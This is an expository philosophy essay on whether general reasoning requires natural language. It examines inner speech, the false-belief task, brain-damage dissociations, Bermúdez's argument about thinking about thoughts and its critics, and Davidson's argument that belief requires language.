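# Whether general reasoning requires language

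## What does it mean to say that reasoning needs language?

Whether human reasoning depends on language is an old and unsettled question in philosophy and cognitive science. Some hold that language makes human thought possible, or at least its most distinctive parts. Others hold that people think in some other medium and use language mainly to communicate their thoughts. Fernyhough (2026) points out in *Inner Speech* that the idea of thought as a silent conversation with oneself has been part of Western philosophy since Plato. In 1637, Descartes observed that animals never put words together to express thoughts, and he took this as evidence that they have no reason at all.

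Researchers still disagree sharply about whether reasoning needs language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* defends nearly the opposite view, that language may be key to central aspects of human intelligence. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to the words "language", "reasoning" and "needs", each of which can mean several things.

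### The terms

Suppose Ana wants milk. She believes the corner shop is shut, because the timetable on her fridge lists Monday as closing day. Then she notices from the date at the top that the timetable is last year's.

Ana's thought "The shop is shut" is a first-order thought, meaning a thought about the world. Her thought "My reason for thinking the shop is shut is an old timetable" is a second-order thought, meaning a thought about a thought. The second-order thought weakens the support for her belief, but it gives her no reason to believe that the shop is open, since the hours may be the same this year. A creature with only first-order thoughts could change its mind by walking past and seeing the lights on, but it could not come to doubt its belief just by examining its reasons for it.

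Metarepresentation means representing a representation as a representation. Ana's timetable and her belief are both representations. She could follow the timetable without ever thinking of it as a statement that might be false. Once she does think of it that way, she is metarepresenting. Second-order thought is the special case where the thing represented is a thought.

Metacognition is a wider notion. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, defines it as the set of skills with which people plan their mental efforts, spot their errors, revise their strategies and accept or reject their conclusions. It can involve a feeling or an explicit judgement. Ana may have had a faint feeling that something was off before she saw the date, and such a feeling can be enough to make a person stop and check. Or she may explicitly judge, "I am probably wrong about the hours, because my source is old." Some researchers,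 whom Proust calls monists, reserve "metacognition" for judgements that one is uncertain, which require metarepresentation. Dualists count the feeling as well. Some of the disagreement about whether an animal has metacognition may therefore be about what the word means.

A natural language is a spoken or signed language that a community shares, such as English or Nicaraguan Sign Language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) uses "natural" for any language a person can learn, including American Sign Language, but not for any mental code that people might be born with. A deaf person who signs fluently therefore has full use of language. A person who can no longer move their mouth to speak still has language if they can read and write.

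The inborn mental code is called the language of thought, a name that causes a good deal of confusion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the hypothesis its first book-length treatment in 1975. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe it as the idea that thinking consists of operations on inner sentences, in a formal code comparable to the machine language of a computer. On this hypothesis, Ana's thought that the shop is shut has separate parts, one for the shop and one for being shut. If a part for the bank replaces the part for the shop, she has the thought that the bank is shut. Porot and Mandelbaum explain that the parts of a picture are harder to separate. One can take the word "red" out of the phrase "a red dog" more easily than one can take the red out of a picture of a red dog, because the same patch of paint shows both the colour and the shape.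 Inner sentences would also allow Ana to reason by form alone. From "if it is Monday, the shop is shut" and "it is Monday", she could conclude that the shop is shut.

The dispute is about whether reasoning needs a natural language, such as English. Someone can believe that all thought has the structure of sentences and still deny that any of it needs a natural language. Porot and Mandelbaum say explicitly that the hypothesis is compatible with reasoning in creatures that have no natural language, and they suggest that African grey parrots might reason in a mental language of their own.

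Inner speech is silently talking to oneself in a natural language, as when Ana says in her head, "Hang on, that's last year's." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have given three answers about what such a sentence does, which can be combined: it expresses a thought Ana already has, it helps her think, or it is itself a thought. If it only expresses a finished thought, she could have reasoned without it. The second answer includes many kinds of help. The philosopher Wade Munroe argues that in some mental arithmetic, a reasoner who silently repeats a number has to interpret the remembered word to go on. The word would then be part of the reasoning, not just a convenient way to remember the number.

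People differ greatly in how much inner speech they have. Fernyhough thinks some people probably have none, though current methods are probably too weak to identify them. Even a confirmed case would not show that people can reason without language, because a person might use words and grammar without hearing a voice in their head.

### The claim about generality

The strongest claim is that all thought, or at least all thought that can be true or false, needs language. It is also the easiest to refute, since a single infant or crow drawing a real inference would be enough. A more interesting claim is compatible with such inferences. On this view, an animal may be very good at finding food or tracking who outranks whom without language, but wordless skill of this kind cannot turn into a general ability to check, criticise and correct reasoning on any subject.

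Ana's reasoning in her kitchen was general because she asked what her reason was and whether it was any good, and the same questions apply to a proof, a rumour about a neighbour or a doctor's diagnosis. To ask them, she has to examine her own reasoning, and a sentence seems well suited to being examined. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a stronger claim, that people can think about a thought only if they hold it in mind as inner speech, in a form that shows its structure. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, which rejects his argument, gives his two central cases as evaluating one's own thinking and working out what other people believe.

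Ana's timetable can illustrate the four abilities in question. She argues when she offers the timetable to her flatmate as a reason to stay in, and the flatmate replies that it is out of date. She takes another person's viewpoint when she realises that her brother, who has the same old timetable, will stay at home on Monday even though the shop is open. She locates her own error when she traces her mistaken belief to the date on the page. She deceives her brother if she deliberately gives him the old timetable so that she can get the last carton of milk.

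A simpler process can also produce the same behavior as each ability. A child may hide a sweet because hiding sweets has worked before, without thinking about what anyone believes. An animal may abandon a method just because it has stopped producing rewards. Most of the experimental work on these questions tries to distinguish the ability from the simpler process, and much of the disagreement is about whether a given experiment succeeded.

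If reasoning is defined in terms of language, the claim that reasoning needs language becomes true by definition. In *Is Language Necessary For Human Thinking?*, Hanna holds that the answer depends on what one means by "thinking". Discursive thinking, which uses concepts and propositions, needs language, while a more basic, sensory kind does not. But Hanna also defines conceptual content as information that the predicates and logical words of natural language express, which already implies that conceptual thinking needs language. Hanna has argued for the link at length elsewhere. To test the claim by experiment, however, researchers have to describe the ability without mentioning language and then see who has it. Fedorenko and colleagues similarly ask anyone who holds that only certain kinds of thought need language to say which kinds, and ideally to name tasks that call on them.

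### Three readings of "needs"

Needing language is more than benefiting from it. Ana may find the mistake faster by muttering to herself, but she needed language only if she could not have found it at all without words. Fedorenko and colleagues treat this distinction as one of four ways in which proposals about language and thought differ. The others are how much of thought the proposal covers, which features of language are supposed to matter, and when language has its effect. People most often skip the question of when, although the claim requires quite different evidence depending on the answer.

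On the first reading, people must use language while they are reasoning. If so, reasoning should always engage the language system, and a person without that system should be unable to reason. An adult who has lost language through brain damage but still reasons well would refute this reading. The loss must affect words and grammar in both speaking and understanding, so a patient who merely cannot pronounce words would not be a counterexample.

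On a second reading, the claim is that people need language to develop the ability to reason, even if they can later reason without it. An adult who still reasons well after losing language to a stroke doesn't refute this, because they had decades of language beforehand. Refuting it would require someone who learned to reason without ever having had a language, such as a deaf child with nobody around who can sign to them.

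If a child with little access to language does badly on reasoning tasks, the result is hard to interpret, because language is also how children get most of their information. A child who cannot follow conversation misses explanations, stories, gossip and much of school. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that lack of access to language harms many aspects of cognition, and attribute this to the loss of a critical source of information. On that account, the child is able to reason but has too little to reason about. A delay followed by success is even weaker evidence that reasoning needs language, since we would expect the same pattern if language were very helpful but not necessary.

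The third reading concerns history. Ana's small correction relied on the seven-day week, clock time, printed opening hours and the idea that a document can go out of date, none of which she invented. Perhaps no community could have developed such concepts without a language in which to fix, teach and argue over them. A patient who lost language in adulthood is not evidence against this, nor is a deaf child without a language, who still grows up among clocks, calendars, pictures and people to copy. Only a community that developed the concepts with no language would refute it. No human community without a language is available to study, so this reading is the hardest of the three to test, and the lack of counterexamples does little to support it.

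Animals come closest to filling the gap. A wild chimpanzee has no language, never had one while growing up, and does not come from a community that had one. If it can do something, that ability doesn't require language on any of the three readings. This conclusion covers only the ability in question. A chimpanzee that infers which box holds the food shows that this inference needs no language, but not whether arguing does. Training also complicates the evidence. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, teaching non-human primates symbols for a concept such as "same" can lead them to succeed at tasks about relations between things. An ape trained this way is no longer a clear case of a mind without symbols.

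### The false-belief task

One test comes up in almost every part of this debate. It grew out of a question that the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978, whether chimpanzees understand that others have mental states. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, describes the standard version of the test as follows.

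1. A child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer.
2. Jill goes away.
3. While Jill is gone, the toy moves to a cupboard, and the child sees this.
4. Jill comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Jill will look for the toy.

The right answer is the drawer. Older children give it. Younger children say the cupboard, where the toy really is.

The test works only if the belief is false. If the toy had stayed in the drawer, a child could answer correctly by saying where the toy is, without considering Jill at all. Once the toy has been moved, the child has to predict Jill's action from what Jill believes, despite knowing where the toy really is. Younger children consistently answer with the toy's real location rather than guessing. With two hiding places, guesses would be right about half the time, and these children score below that. Wellman reports that children all over the world go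 from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat earlier in some places than in others.

The standard version of the task is a brief story followed by a spoken question, so a child may fail because the question was hard to follow. Researchers who want to test an ape, an infant or a person with severe language loss must find a way to ask the question without sentences, and then show that the new version still measures the same thing.

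The other caution is that understanding false belief is only one step in taking another's viewpoint. In the sequence Wellman sets out, preschoolers in North America and Europe first grasp that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can lack knowledge, then that someone can believe something false, and last that someone can hide an emotion. Children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp that someone can lack knowledge before they grasp that people can believe different things. An animal might manage some of these steps and fail at others, so the claim that it can take another's viewpoint is too vague to be a result.

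### Why a dissociation is stronger evidence than a correlation

Children's language and their false-belief scores both improve over the preschool years, but this correlation doesn't show that better language causes the higher scores. Understanding other people may help children learn words, both abilities may grow with age and conversation, or children with better language may simply understand the test question better.

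Brain damage raises the same problem. Suppose a stroke leaves a man unable either to form sentences or to solve logic puzzles. He may have needed language to solve the puzzles, or the stroke may have damaged two separate systems. Fedorenko and colleagues say such joint damage is to be expected, because the language areas lie close to areas that support other high-level functions. Even a hundred patients with both impairments would not settle which explanation is right.

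Now suppose that another patient has lost language just as completely but solves the puzzles. This is a dissociation, meaning that one ability is intact while another is gone. This case is stronger evidence than the hundred joint failures because the claim that reasoning needs language allows no exceptions. One sound case of reasoning without language refutes it, at least for language in use and for that kind of puzzle.

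To show that two abilities rest on separate systems, neuropsychologists often want a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern of the first. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the reason to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. If brain damage spares one task and impairs another, the impaired task may just be the more fragile of the two. A second patient who fails the first task and passes the second makes that explanation much less likely. The claim that reasoning needs language is easier to refute, since it takes only one patient who reasons without language. The reverse case, a fluent talker who reasons badly, shows that language is not enough for reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss such cases at length, but the cases have no bearing on whether language is necessary.

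A dissociation is weaker evidence if the patient has more language left than the tests detected, or if the puzzles were too easy to require the ability in question. Davies argues that researchers reason from dissociations as other scientists reason from data, by looking for the best explanation, and that no special rule of logic makes the pattern a proof. Davies also discusses the possibility that a patient reaches normal performance after an injury by using intact parts of the mind in a new way. A patient who reasons this way still reasons without language, so language is not strictly necessary. But healthy people might use language for the same task, and finding out whether they do requires studying healthy people.

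## Must a thought be put into words before it can be thought about?

To doubt her belief about the corner shop, Ana had to think about the belief itself. Writing it down would have helped, because a sentence on paper doesn't change while its author examines it. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that words help in much the same way even when nobody writes them down. In *Magic words* (1998), Clark compares words to sextants, compasses, maps and slide rules, which do calculations for the brain or make them easier.

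In *Embodiment, Action, and Cognitive Extension*, Clark describes how putting a thought into words turns it into an object that a person can think about. This first step doesn't require a second-order thought, meaning a thought about a thought. Ana can say "The shop is shut" while thinking only about the shop. But once she has said it, she can repeat the sentence, ask whether it is true and ask how she knows. Clark calls these reflective abilities "second-order cognitive dynamics". Words may be especially suitable for this because, as the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan reports in *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, Clark regards them as resistant to context and independent of any one sense. The word "shop" stays the same whether Ana is looking at the shop, remembering it or smelling its bread.

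José Luis Bermúdez accepts this account in *Thinking without Words* (2003) but considers it incomplete. Clark shows that people use words to examine their thoughts, but Bermúdez wants an argument that only language users can do so. Accountants use spreadsheets to add, but that doesn't show that addition requires them. Clark later moved closer to the view that language is necessary. *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006) presents thinking about thinking as perhaps the best candidate for a distinctively human ability, and as one that could not exist without language, though this leaves open why it could not.

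### Bermúdez's argument

According to Bermúdez, a creature that cannot think about words cannot think about thoughts either. His slogan is that intentional ascent (moving from thinking about the world to thinking about thoughts) requires semantic ascent (moving from using words to thinking about words). For example, Ana uses words when she says "The shop is shut", and thinks about words when she wonders whether "shut" means closed for the day or for good.

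The 2003 version starts from an idea of the philosopher Michael Dummett, as Butterfill (2004) explains in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*. Dummett held that thinking about a thought requires thinking about its vehicle, which is whatever carries the thought, as ink carries a printed sentence. Bermúdez then goes through the possible vehicles and eliminates all but one. A chapter from 2018 spells out the elimination in more detail. Daphne Bernués and Marta Jorba, the critics who wrote *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, lay it out in nine steps, which come down to six:

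1. The thinking in question is conscious, so the thought that it is about must take a conscious form.
2. A conscious form is either like a sentence or like an image.
3. The form must show the thought's structure, meaning how its parts make up the whole.
4. Images do not show this structure.
5. Sentences do show it, but nobody is conscious of sentences in the language of thought.
6. Therefore the thought must take the form of a natural-language sentence.

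Suppose Ana knows that if it is Monday, the shop is shut. She walks past, sees dark windows and thinks, "The shop is shut, so it must be Monday." Then she asks herself whether that follows. It doesn't, because the shop might also shut on public holidays, or the owner might be ill.

The first step separates this kind of checking from a correction prompted by mere unease. Bermúdez is concerned with the case where Ana deliberately considers how her premises and conclusion are related. She can't do that unless she has them in mind.

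The argument depends mostly on the requirement about structure. "The shop is shut" is the second half of Ana's conditional, and she reasoned as if it were the first half. To find the mistake, she has to notice that the conditional has two halves and that her observation matches the wrong one. She could not do this if each thought were an unbroken whole, because the conditional would have no halves for her to compare.

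Suppose she tries to check her reasoning with images. She pictures the dark shop next to a calendar open at Monday. The same picture would suit "If it is Monday, the shop is shut", "If the shop is shut, it is Monday" and "It is Monday and the shop is shut". Her mistake was to confuse the first with the second, so the picture can't help her find it. Bermúdez makes a similar point about maps, in a passage that Martínez-Manrique and Vicente quote in *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought* (2010). Maps are useful for guiding action because they resemble what they represent. But to ask whether one map follows from another, we have to read each as stating a proposition, and Bermúdez thinks we understand how to do that only with sentences.

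The language of thought would have the right structure, and Ana's brain may well use it, but she can't inspect it, just as she can't see the machine code running on her phone. That leaves only natural-language sentences. Once she says to herself, "If it's Monday, the shop is shut; the shop is shut; so it's Monday", she can see that the second step matches the "then" part of the first, when it should match the "if" part.

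Bermúdez allows the sentence to be inner speech or one that someone says aloud, writes down or pictures in writing. A person without an inner voice is therefore not automatically a counterexample, though the claim is still about the use of language.

### What the conclusion rules out and what it allows

Bermúdez doesn't deny that animals and infants think. Much of the 2003 book argues that they do. In one of its later chapters, *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, he asks which kinds of thinking they must lack and what simpler relatives of those kinds they might have. The main pairs are these:

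| Needs language, according to Bermúdez | Does not need language |
|---|---|
| Judging how well the evidence supports a belief | Changing a belief when the evidence changes |
| Wanting to be rid of a desire | Having the desire |
| Attributing beliefs to others | Attributing perceptions and simple goals to others |
| Applying "not", "if" or "every" to whole thoughts | Drawing similar inferences in limited areas |

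Bermúdez calls the attribution of perceptions perceptual mindreading and the attribution of beliefs propositional mindreading. Suppose Ana's brother is standing at the open fridge. To realise that he can see the milk, Ana only has to connect him with the fact that there is milk in the fridge. To realise that he believes the shop is shut, she has to represent how things are according to him, which may be wrong, and so she is thinking about a thought. The term "propositional attitude" covers beliefs and similar states, such as hoping or fearing that something is the case.

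Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, suggests that the experiments usually cited as evidence of mindreading in creatures without language are best read as showing perceptual mindreading. He makes similar conjectures about the other rows of the table. In a handbook chapter, he notes that the best-known tests of animal metacognition concern uncertainty about perceptual judgements, which he does not regard as depending on language. These distinctions are reasonable, but if every success by a creature without language is attributed to the simpler ability, no experiment could refute the claim. Bermúdez guards against this in one case by accepting the false-belief task as a test of propositional mindreading.

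The last row of the table is the hardest to accept. Bermúdez holds that to think a thought containing "not", one must be able to think about how the truth of one thought depends on the truth of another. That would be thinking about thoughts, so it would need language. Butterfill objects that Bermúdez states this premise without arguing for it. Someone who thinks that the cat is not here is thinking about the cat, and Bermúdez himself agrees that they are not thinking about truth in that sense, so it is unclear what role the ability to think about truth plays. This premise looks like the weakest part of the book's case, though the argument about checking one's reasoning does not depend on it.

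The conclusion also doesn't apply to much of human reasoning. In a review of the book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a thirsty man who knows there is cold beer in the fridge and walks over to get it. The man acts on a desire and a belief, but he is reasoning about the beer and the fridge, and doesn't have to think about his desire or his belief. Carruthers accuses Bermúdez of treating reflection on one's own desires as part of ordinary practical reasoning, and so of making animals seem more different from humans than they are.

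Bermúdez has come to stress that intentional ascent, or thinking about thoughts, is rare. He argues that philosophers greatly overstate the role of propositional attitudes in human social life (Bermúdez 2009). For example, Ana can buy milk by taking it to the till and paying, without thinking about what the shopkeeper believes. If intentional ascent is rare, the claim that it requires language is more plausible, but also less useful for explaining human intelligence in general.

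### Does thinking about a thought have to be conscious?

Robert Lurz (2007), in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, objects that Bermúdez's argument rests on the implausible empirical assumption that attributing beliefs is a conscious activity. Lurz points to studies suggesting that children over four attribute beliefs to others by a process they have no access to. If children can do this unconsciously, perhaps an animal can too, and the language of thought would be a perfectly good vehicle for it. Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion. He says many people might grant that language is involved when our conscious thoughts are immediately available for further thought, but that it does not follow that the basic ability to attribute thoughts depends on language. He adds that some people with aphasia appear to keep that ability.

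Bermúdez responds by limiting the claim to conscious intentional ascent, leaving open whether there is an unconscious kind. This protects the argument but makes its conclusion much weaker. In the 2003 chapter, Bermúdez concluded that creatures without language cannot attribute beliefs. The limited argument shows at most that they cannot do so consciously, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish whether a chimpanzee was doing it consciously. The argument also does not explain what consciousness adds. Perhaps conscious checking is special because a person can deliberately apply it to any subject, whereas an unconscious process works only on the problems it developed for. If so, language would be important to general reasoning, but this suggestion needs its own evidence.

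Lurz also argues that if Bermúdez's reasoning worked, it would rule out the rudimentary reasoning about what leads to what that Bermúdez allows some animals. A crow, for example, might drop a nut on a road because the fall will crack it. If the crow consciously considers how the drop and the crack are related, it would seem to need a conscious representation that shows this structure. By Bermúdez's own elimination, that could only be a sentence, so the crow could not reason after all. If the crow's reasoning instead runs on unconscious representations, Bermúdez needs to explain why reasoning about beliefs could not run on them as well.

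The best reply uses a distinction from Bermúdez's 2018 chapter. A thought can be conscious in the sense that someone is consciously thinking it, or in the sense that someone is consciously thinking about it. He claims that only the second requires words. The crow can think about the nut and the road without examining its own thought, so it doesn't need to see how that thought is structured. This seems to me a fair answer, but it depends entirely on the claim that anyone who thinks about a thought must first be able to see its structure.

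### Must the thinker be aware of what carries the thought?

Lurz's last objection is that Bermúdez confuses thoughts with their vehicles, which are whatever carries the thoughts in the brain. When Ana reads a timetable, she is aware of the opening hours and may not notice the typeface. Similarly, she has to be aware of her premises to check them, but she may not have to be aware of their vehicle, which could then be an unconscious sentence in the language of thought. As Lurz presents it, Bermúdez's answer seems to be that people who inspect their thoughts always find words. Lurz denies this, arguing that people have some thoughts that do not come in words, even if they can put them into words afterwards.

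A further possibility, which Martínez-Manrique and Vicente quote from Lurz, is that what carries a thought may differ from what a person attends to in order to keep the thought in mind. A string tied around a finger can help someone keep an appointment in mind, but it has none of the thought's structure. Ana might likewise hold on to her belief by picturing the timetable, while an unconscious code supplies the structure. Bermúdez's elimination works only if a single item has to be both conscious and structured. He gives no convincing reason why it must, and this is probably the most serious gap in the argument.

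Butterfill finds another problem with arguing by elimination. Bermúdez admits that we have little idea what the vehicle of wordless thought might be, so he can hardly have ruled it out. Even if the elimination succeeded, it would not explain why people can examine only thoughts that take the form of sentences they use to communicate.

Some people report conscious thoughts that have neither words nor images, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. He collects these reports by giving participants a device that beeps at random moments of the day, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Bernués and Jorba argue that a participant who refers to one of these thoughts as "this thought" is already thinking about a thought that never took the form of a sentence.

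The reports count against the claim that every conscious thought is like a sentence or an image. They are weaker evidence that people can examine a thought without language, because the participants later describe their thoughts in an interview and may be examining them in the words they use there. Language may also be involved without anyone noticing it. In *The Linguistic Determination of Conscious Thought Contents*, Vicente and Jorba argue that the mechanisms behind inner speech also determine the content of unsymbolized thoughts.

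### Can an image show structure?

Ana's picture of a dark shop and a calendar could not show her mistake, but a better drawing would show it at least as clearly as the sentences do. She could draw a large circle for all the days when the shop is shut and a small circle inside it for Mondays. From the dark windows, she can infer that today belongs somewhere in the large circle, but not that it belongs in the small one.

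Bernués and Jorba give a simpler case. Jan is taller than Júlia, and Júlia is taller than Mia, so Jan is taller than Mia. A person could check this by picturing the three of them in order of height.

Bermúdez could say of these drawings, as he does of maps, that they prove nothing until someone interprets them. A circle stands for Mondays only if someone takes it that way. He could also say that people usually learn to use such diagrams from spoken or written explanations. But that would show only that language helps people learn the technique, whereas he claims that they need a sentence while they are thinking.

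A more promising defence is that diagrams can represent only a limited range of thoughts. Circles work well for "all" and "none", but it is hard to draw the thought that Ana's brother hopes she doesn't know he has finished the milk. Natural language can express that thought and a great many others with the same vocabulary and grammar. If this defence is right, language is special because it can show the structure of far more thoughts than images can. This conclusion is weaker than Bermúdez's, but it fits well with the idea that language makes reasoning general.

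### Are words any clearer than images?

Martínez-Manrique and Vicente argue that words need interpretation just as maps do. Much inner speech consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", which do not spell out a whole thought. Full sentences are often ambiguous too. "Mary had a little lamb" could be about a pet or a meal. If people can examine their thoughts using words that need interpretation, the need for interpretation is no reason to reject maps and images for the same purpose.

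Martínez-Manrique and Vicente suggest that words draw attention to a thought without carrying it. For example, a chairperson can tell a speaker that time is up by saying "no time" or by pointing at a watch. They make an exception for thinking about the words themselves, as when someone preparing a talk tries out different phrasings.

Bermúdez replies that unconscious processes settle the meaning before the inner speech reaches consciousness. When Ana hears "the meeting!" in her head, she already knows which meeting she has in mind. If the words came first and the interpretation followed, Bermúdez argues, the thinker would have to be conscious of both the ambiguous words and a second representation with a definite meaning. That doesn't match what it is like to run through an argument in one's head.

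This is a plausible description of inner speech, but it describes mental images equally well. When Ana pictures the shop, she doesn't wonder which building it is. So the description gives words no advantage over images, and Bermúdez has to rely on the claim that words show structure better.

Bernués and Jorba argue against that claim with a dilemma. If unconscious processes determine what a piece of inner speech means, then "supermarket!" can carry the same thought as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes", and the extra words seem to contribute nothing. If the extra words matter because they display the thought's structure, it is hard to say how many are enough. Ordinary grammar often hides logical structure, so a full display might require a logical formula, and hardly anyone thinks in formulas.

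Bermúdez has a good answer to the second half of this. By "structure" he means only that a person who can think that the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant must also be able to think other things about the church and about the restaurant, and to think of other things as being to the left of one another. A sentence separates these abilities well enough. Natural language can also deal with subtler logical differences. If every farmer beats a donkey, it may be the same donkey or a different one for each farmer, and medieval logicians explained this difference in Latin. Even a logician who wants a formula usually has to start from a sentence.

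Bermúdez's answer to the first half is less complete. He says that inner speech makes a thought available for reflection once the meaning of the words is settled, and that he never claimed it settles that meaning. But the single word "supermarket!" does not show the parts of the thought that Bernués and Jorba attach to it. Either a person can reflect on that thought anyway, in which case the words need not show its structure, or reflection requires a fuller sentence. Bermúdez prefers the second option and doubts that fragments play much part in intentional ascent. Bernués and Jorba complain that this turns an everyday ability into a rare skill of people trained in logic. The complaint goes too far, since Ana needs no training to say a full sentence to herself. But Bermúdez still has to show that people switch to full sentences whenever they check their reasoning.

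Langland-Hassan raises a more basic problem about what inner speech consists of. It seems always to represent the sounds of words, which is why people can use it to judge silently whether "ate" rhymes with "eight". If it represents only sounds, it doesn't carry a thought about the shop. If it also has a meaning, Langland-Hassan argues, it must consist of at least two mental states that occur together, one for the sound and one for the meaning. But nothing shows that the state with the meaning is in English. When Ana reflects on what she has just said to herself, she may be thinking about a state in some other code. Bermúdez finds it implausible that people experience inner speech as mere sound, and he is probably right. But two states can occur together without feeling like two, so the experience doesn't show that inner speech is a single state.

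### Are words needed only to justify an inference?

Bernués and Jorba also think the argument gets the psychology wrong. They describe a person who sees a light on at home, remembers a newspaper page about a public holiday, and concludes that their partner, a teacher, is home early. None of this has to happen in words. But Bermúdez can accept the example without giving up any part of his view, because this person is thinking about the light, the holiday and the partner, and never asks whether the reasoning is any good.

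Their second example is harder for him to explain. A mother finds pillows under her daughter's blanket and realises, apparently without saying anything to herself, that the daughter has sneaked out and falsely believes the trick has worked. The idea that she could do this without words is only an intuition, but it has some support from experiments in which adults follow a character's false belief while repeating speech aloud.

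Bernués and Jorba also cite a 2024 study of children aged four to six, an age at which many psychologists think inner speech has barely developed. The children learned a made-up category, "blickets", and pointed out which toys belonged to it. The experimenters asked the children how sure they were. Then someone introduced as an expert chose different toys. The children became less confident and then explored the toys more. Bernués and Jorba conclude that the children were consciously weighing the support for their beliefs without inner speech.

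That may be so, but the study is poor evidence against Bermúdez, because the children could already talk and the question "How sure are you that these toys are blickets?" put the belief into words for them. Bermúdez allows a sentence spoken aloud to serve in place of inner speech, and he never requires the thinker to be the speaker.

A defender of Bermúdez could also give up the psychological claim and keep a claim about justification, a reading that Bernués and Jorba credit to the philosopher Zoe Drayson. On this reading, Ana can see without words that her conclusion doesn't follow, but only words can justify her in thinking so. Bernués and Jorba reply that the 2018 argument is plainly about how people think, since its steps concern what is conscious and in what form. They also doubt the claim about justification. An inference's validity doesn't depend on anyone reciting it, and if a person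 without inner speech checks an inference carefully and gets it right, it seems wrong to say that they have no justification.

The claim about justification is more convincing when someone else asks for the reason. If Ana's flatmate asks why it needn't be Monday, Ana has to give her reason in a form the flatmate can understand and challenge, and for most reasons that means using language.

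## Do arguing and the idea of being wrong depend on talking with others?

When Ana's flatmate asks for her reasons, she has to put them into words. Some philosophers and psychologists give conversation a much larger role. They think people come to ask whether a belief is true, or a reason is any good, because they talk with others who disagree with them.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took the most extreme position, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language has no beliefs, hopes, fears or desires. Bermúdez accepts that animals and infants have many beliefs about the world and denies them only thoughts about thoughts.

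### Davidson's argument

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, and Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, both set out the argument step by step. Their versions combine as follows:

1. A creature that hopes, fears or wants anything must also have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. Beliefs can be true or false, so a creature with the concept of belief must grasp the difference between how things are and how someone takes them to be.
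4. A creature can grasp this difference only if its life gives it occasion to apply it.
5. Only interpreting another speaker gives it that occasion.
6. Therefore, only a creature with language has beliefs, hopes, fears or desires.

The opening step is plausible, since Ana can't hope that the shop is open unless she believes that there is a shop. The claim that believers need the concept of belief is much less obvious, and Davidson supports it with the example of a coin. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. If he is surprised, he comes to believe that there is no coin and also realises that his earlier belief was false. That realisation is a thought about a belief, and Davidson thinks that surprise always involves such a thought.

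Roger Fellows defends Davidson's conclusion with a different argument in *Animal Belief* (2000). Fellows holds that a believer must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and then finds the pocket empty may have held a false belief all along, or the coin may have since fallen out.

To see why Davidson brings in language, suppose Ana doesn't know her new neighbour's language. The neighbour says a certain word whenever there is milk around, and one day says it while looking at a jug of white paint. Ana can conclude that the word covers white liquids in general, or that it means "milk" and the neighbour has mistaken the paint for milk. To consider the second possibility, she needs the idea that a person can be wrong. Interpreters face such choices all the time, because they have to assume that a speaker is mostly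 right about her surroundings and mostly rational, and these assumptions sometimes conflict.

This shows at most that language is enough for the concept of belief. Davidson needs to show that nothing else would be enough, and in "Rational Animals" he admits that he has no proof. Instead he offers an analogy with triangulation, in which a surveyor finds the distance to something by sighting it from two places. If Davidson were bolted to the earth, he could tell which direction a tree was in, but he couldn't make sense of the question of how far away it was. Similarly, he thinks, a creature on its own has only its own view of the world, so it can't make sense of the idea that its view is wrong. It needs a second creature looking at the same thing and a language in which to compare views.

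*Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. One day the light is bad, and one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now sees an example of a mistake. A lone monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but according to Davidson it could never think that it had made a mistake.

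The example helps Davidson, but neither monkey speaks, so he still has to show why speech is needed. He later wrote that it is not enough for two creatures to react to each other and to the same object, and that "only communication can provide the concept" of objectivity. Roskies sees nothing in triangulation that requires speech rather than some other kind of joint activity.

### Can a creature have beliefs without the concept of belief?

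The argument fails most clearly at its second step. Ludwig imagines seeing a man on a hillside and walking towards him. Two minutes later, he sees a small withered tree in the same spot. He also believes that men do not turn into trees and that two things can't occupy one place, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, and he gives up the belief that a man was there. Every belief in this story is about the man, the tree or the hillside. As Ludwig points out, none of this requires the concept of belief.

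This correction is entirely first-order. A creature needs beliefs that can conflict and some tendency to get rid of conflicts, but it needn't be able to think "I was wrong". Likewise, someone could stop expecting to find the coin in that pocket and start looking elsewhere without having that thought.

Davidson could reply that whatever guides such a creature isn't belief. He had independent reasons for thinking so. When a dog chases a cat up a maple, nothing seems to settle whether the dog believes that the cat went up the maple or that it went up the tree, and Davidson concluded that the dog has no belief with a definite content. Roskies answers that this would follow only if language alone could supply definite content, and that it isn't obvious that all human beliefs have definite content. Ludwig compares describing a dog's beliefs in English to measuring temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit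 assign different numbers to the same temperature, and both are right. Likewise, several English sentences may fit the dog's belief equally well, which is no reason to deny that the dog has one.

Roskies also tests Davidson's argument against what psychologists know about children. Suppose that having the concept of belief means passing the false-belief task. Two- and three-year-olds typically fail the standard version, yet they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If so, beliefs don't require the concept of belief. Some psychologists think the standard task is too hard and that infants pass a nonverbal version. If that is right, the concept of belief doesn't require language, so one of Davidson's steps still fails.

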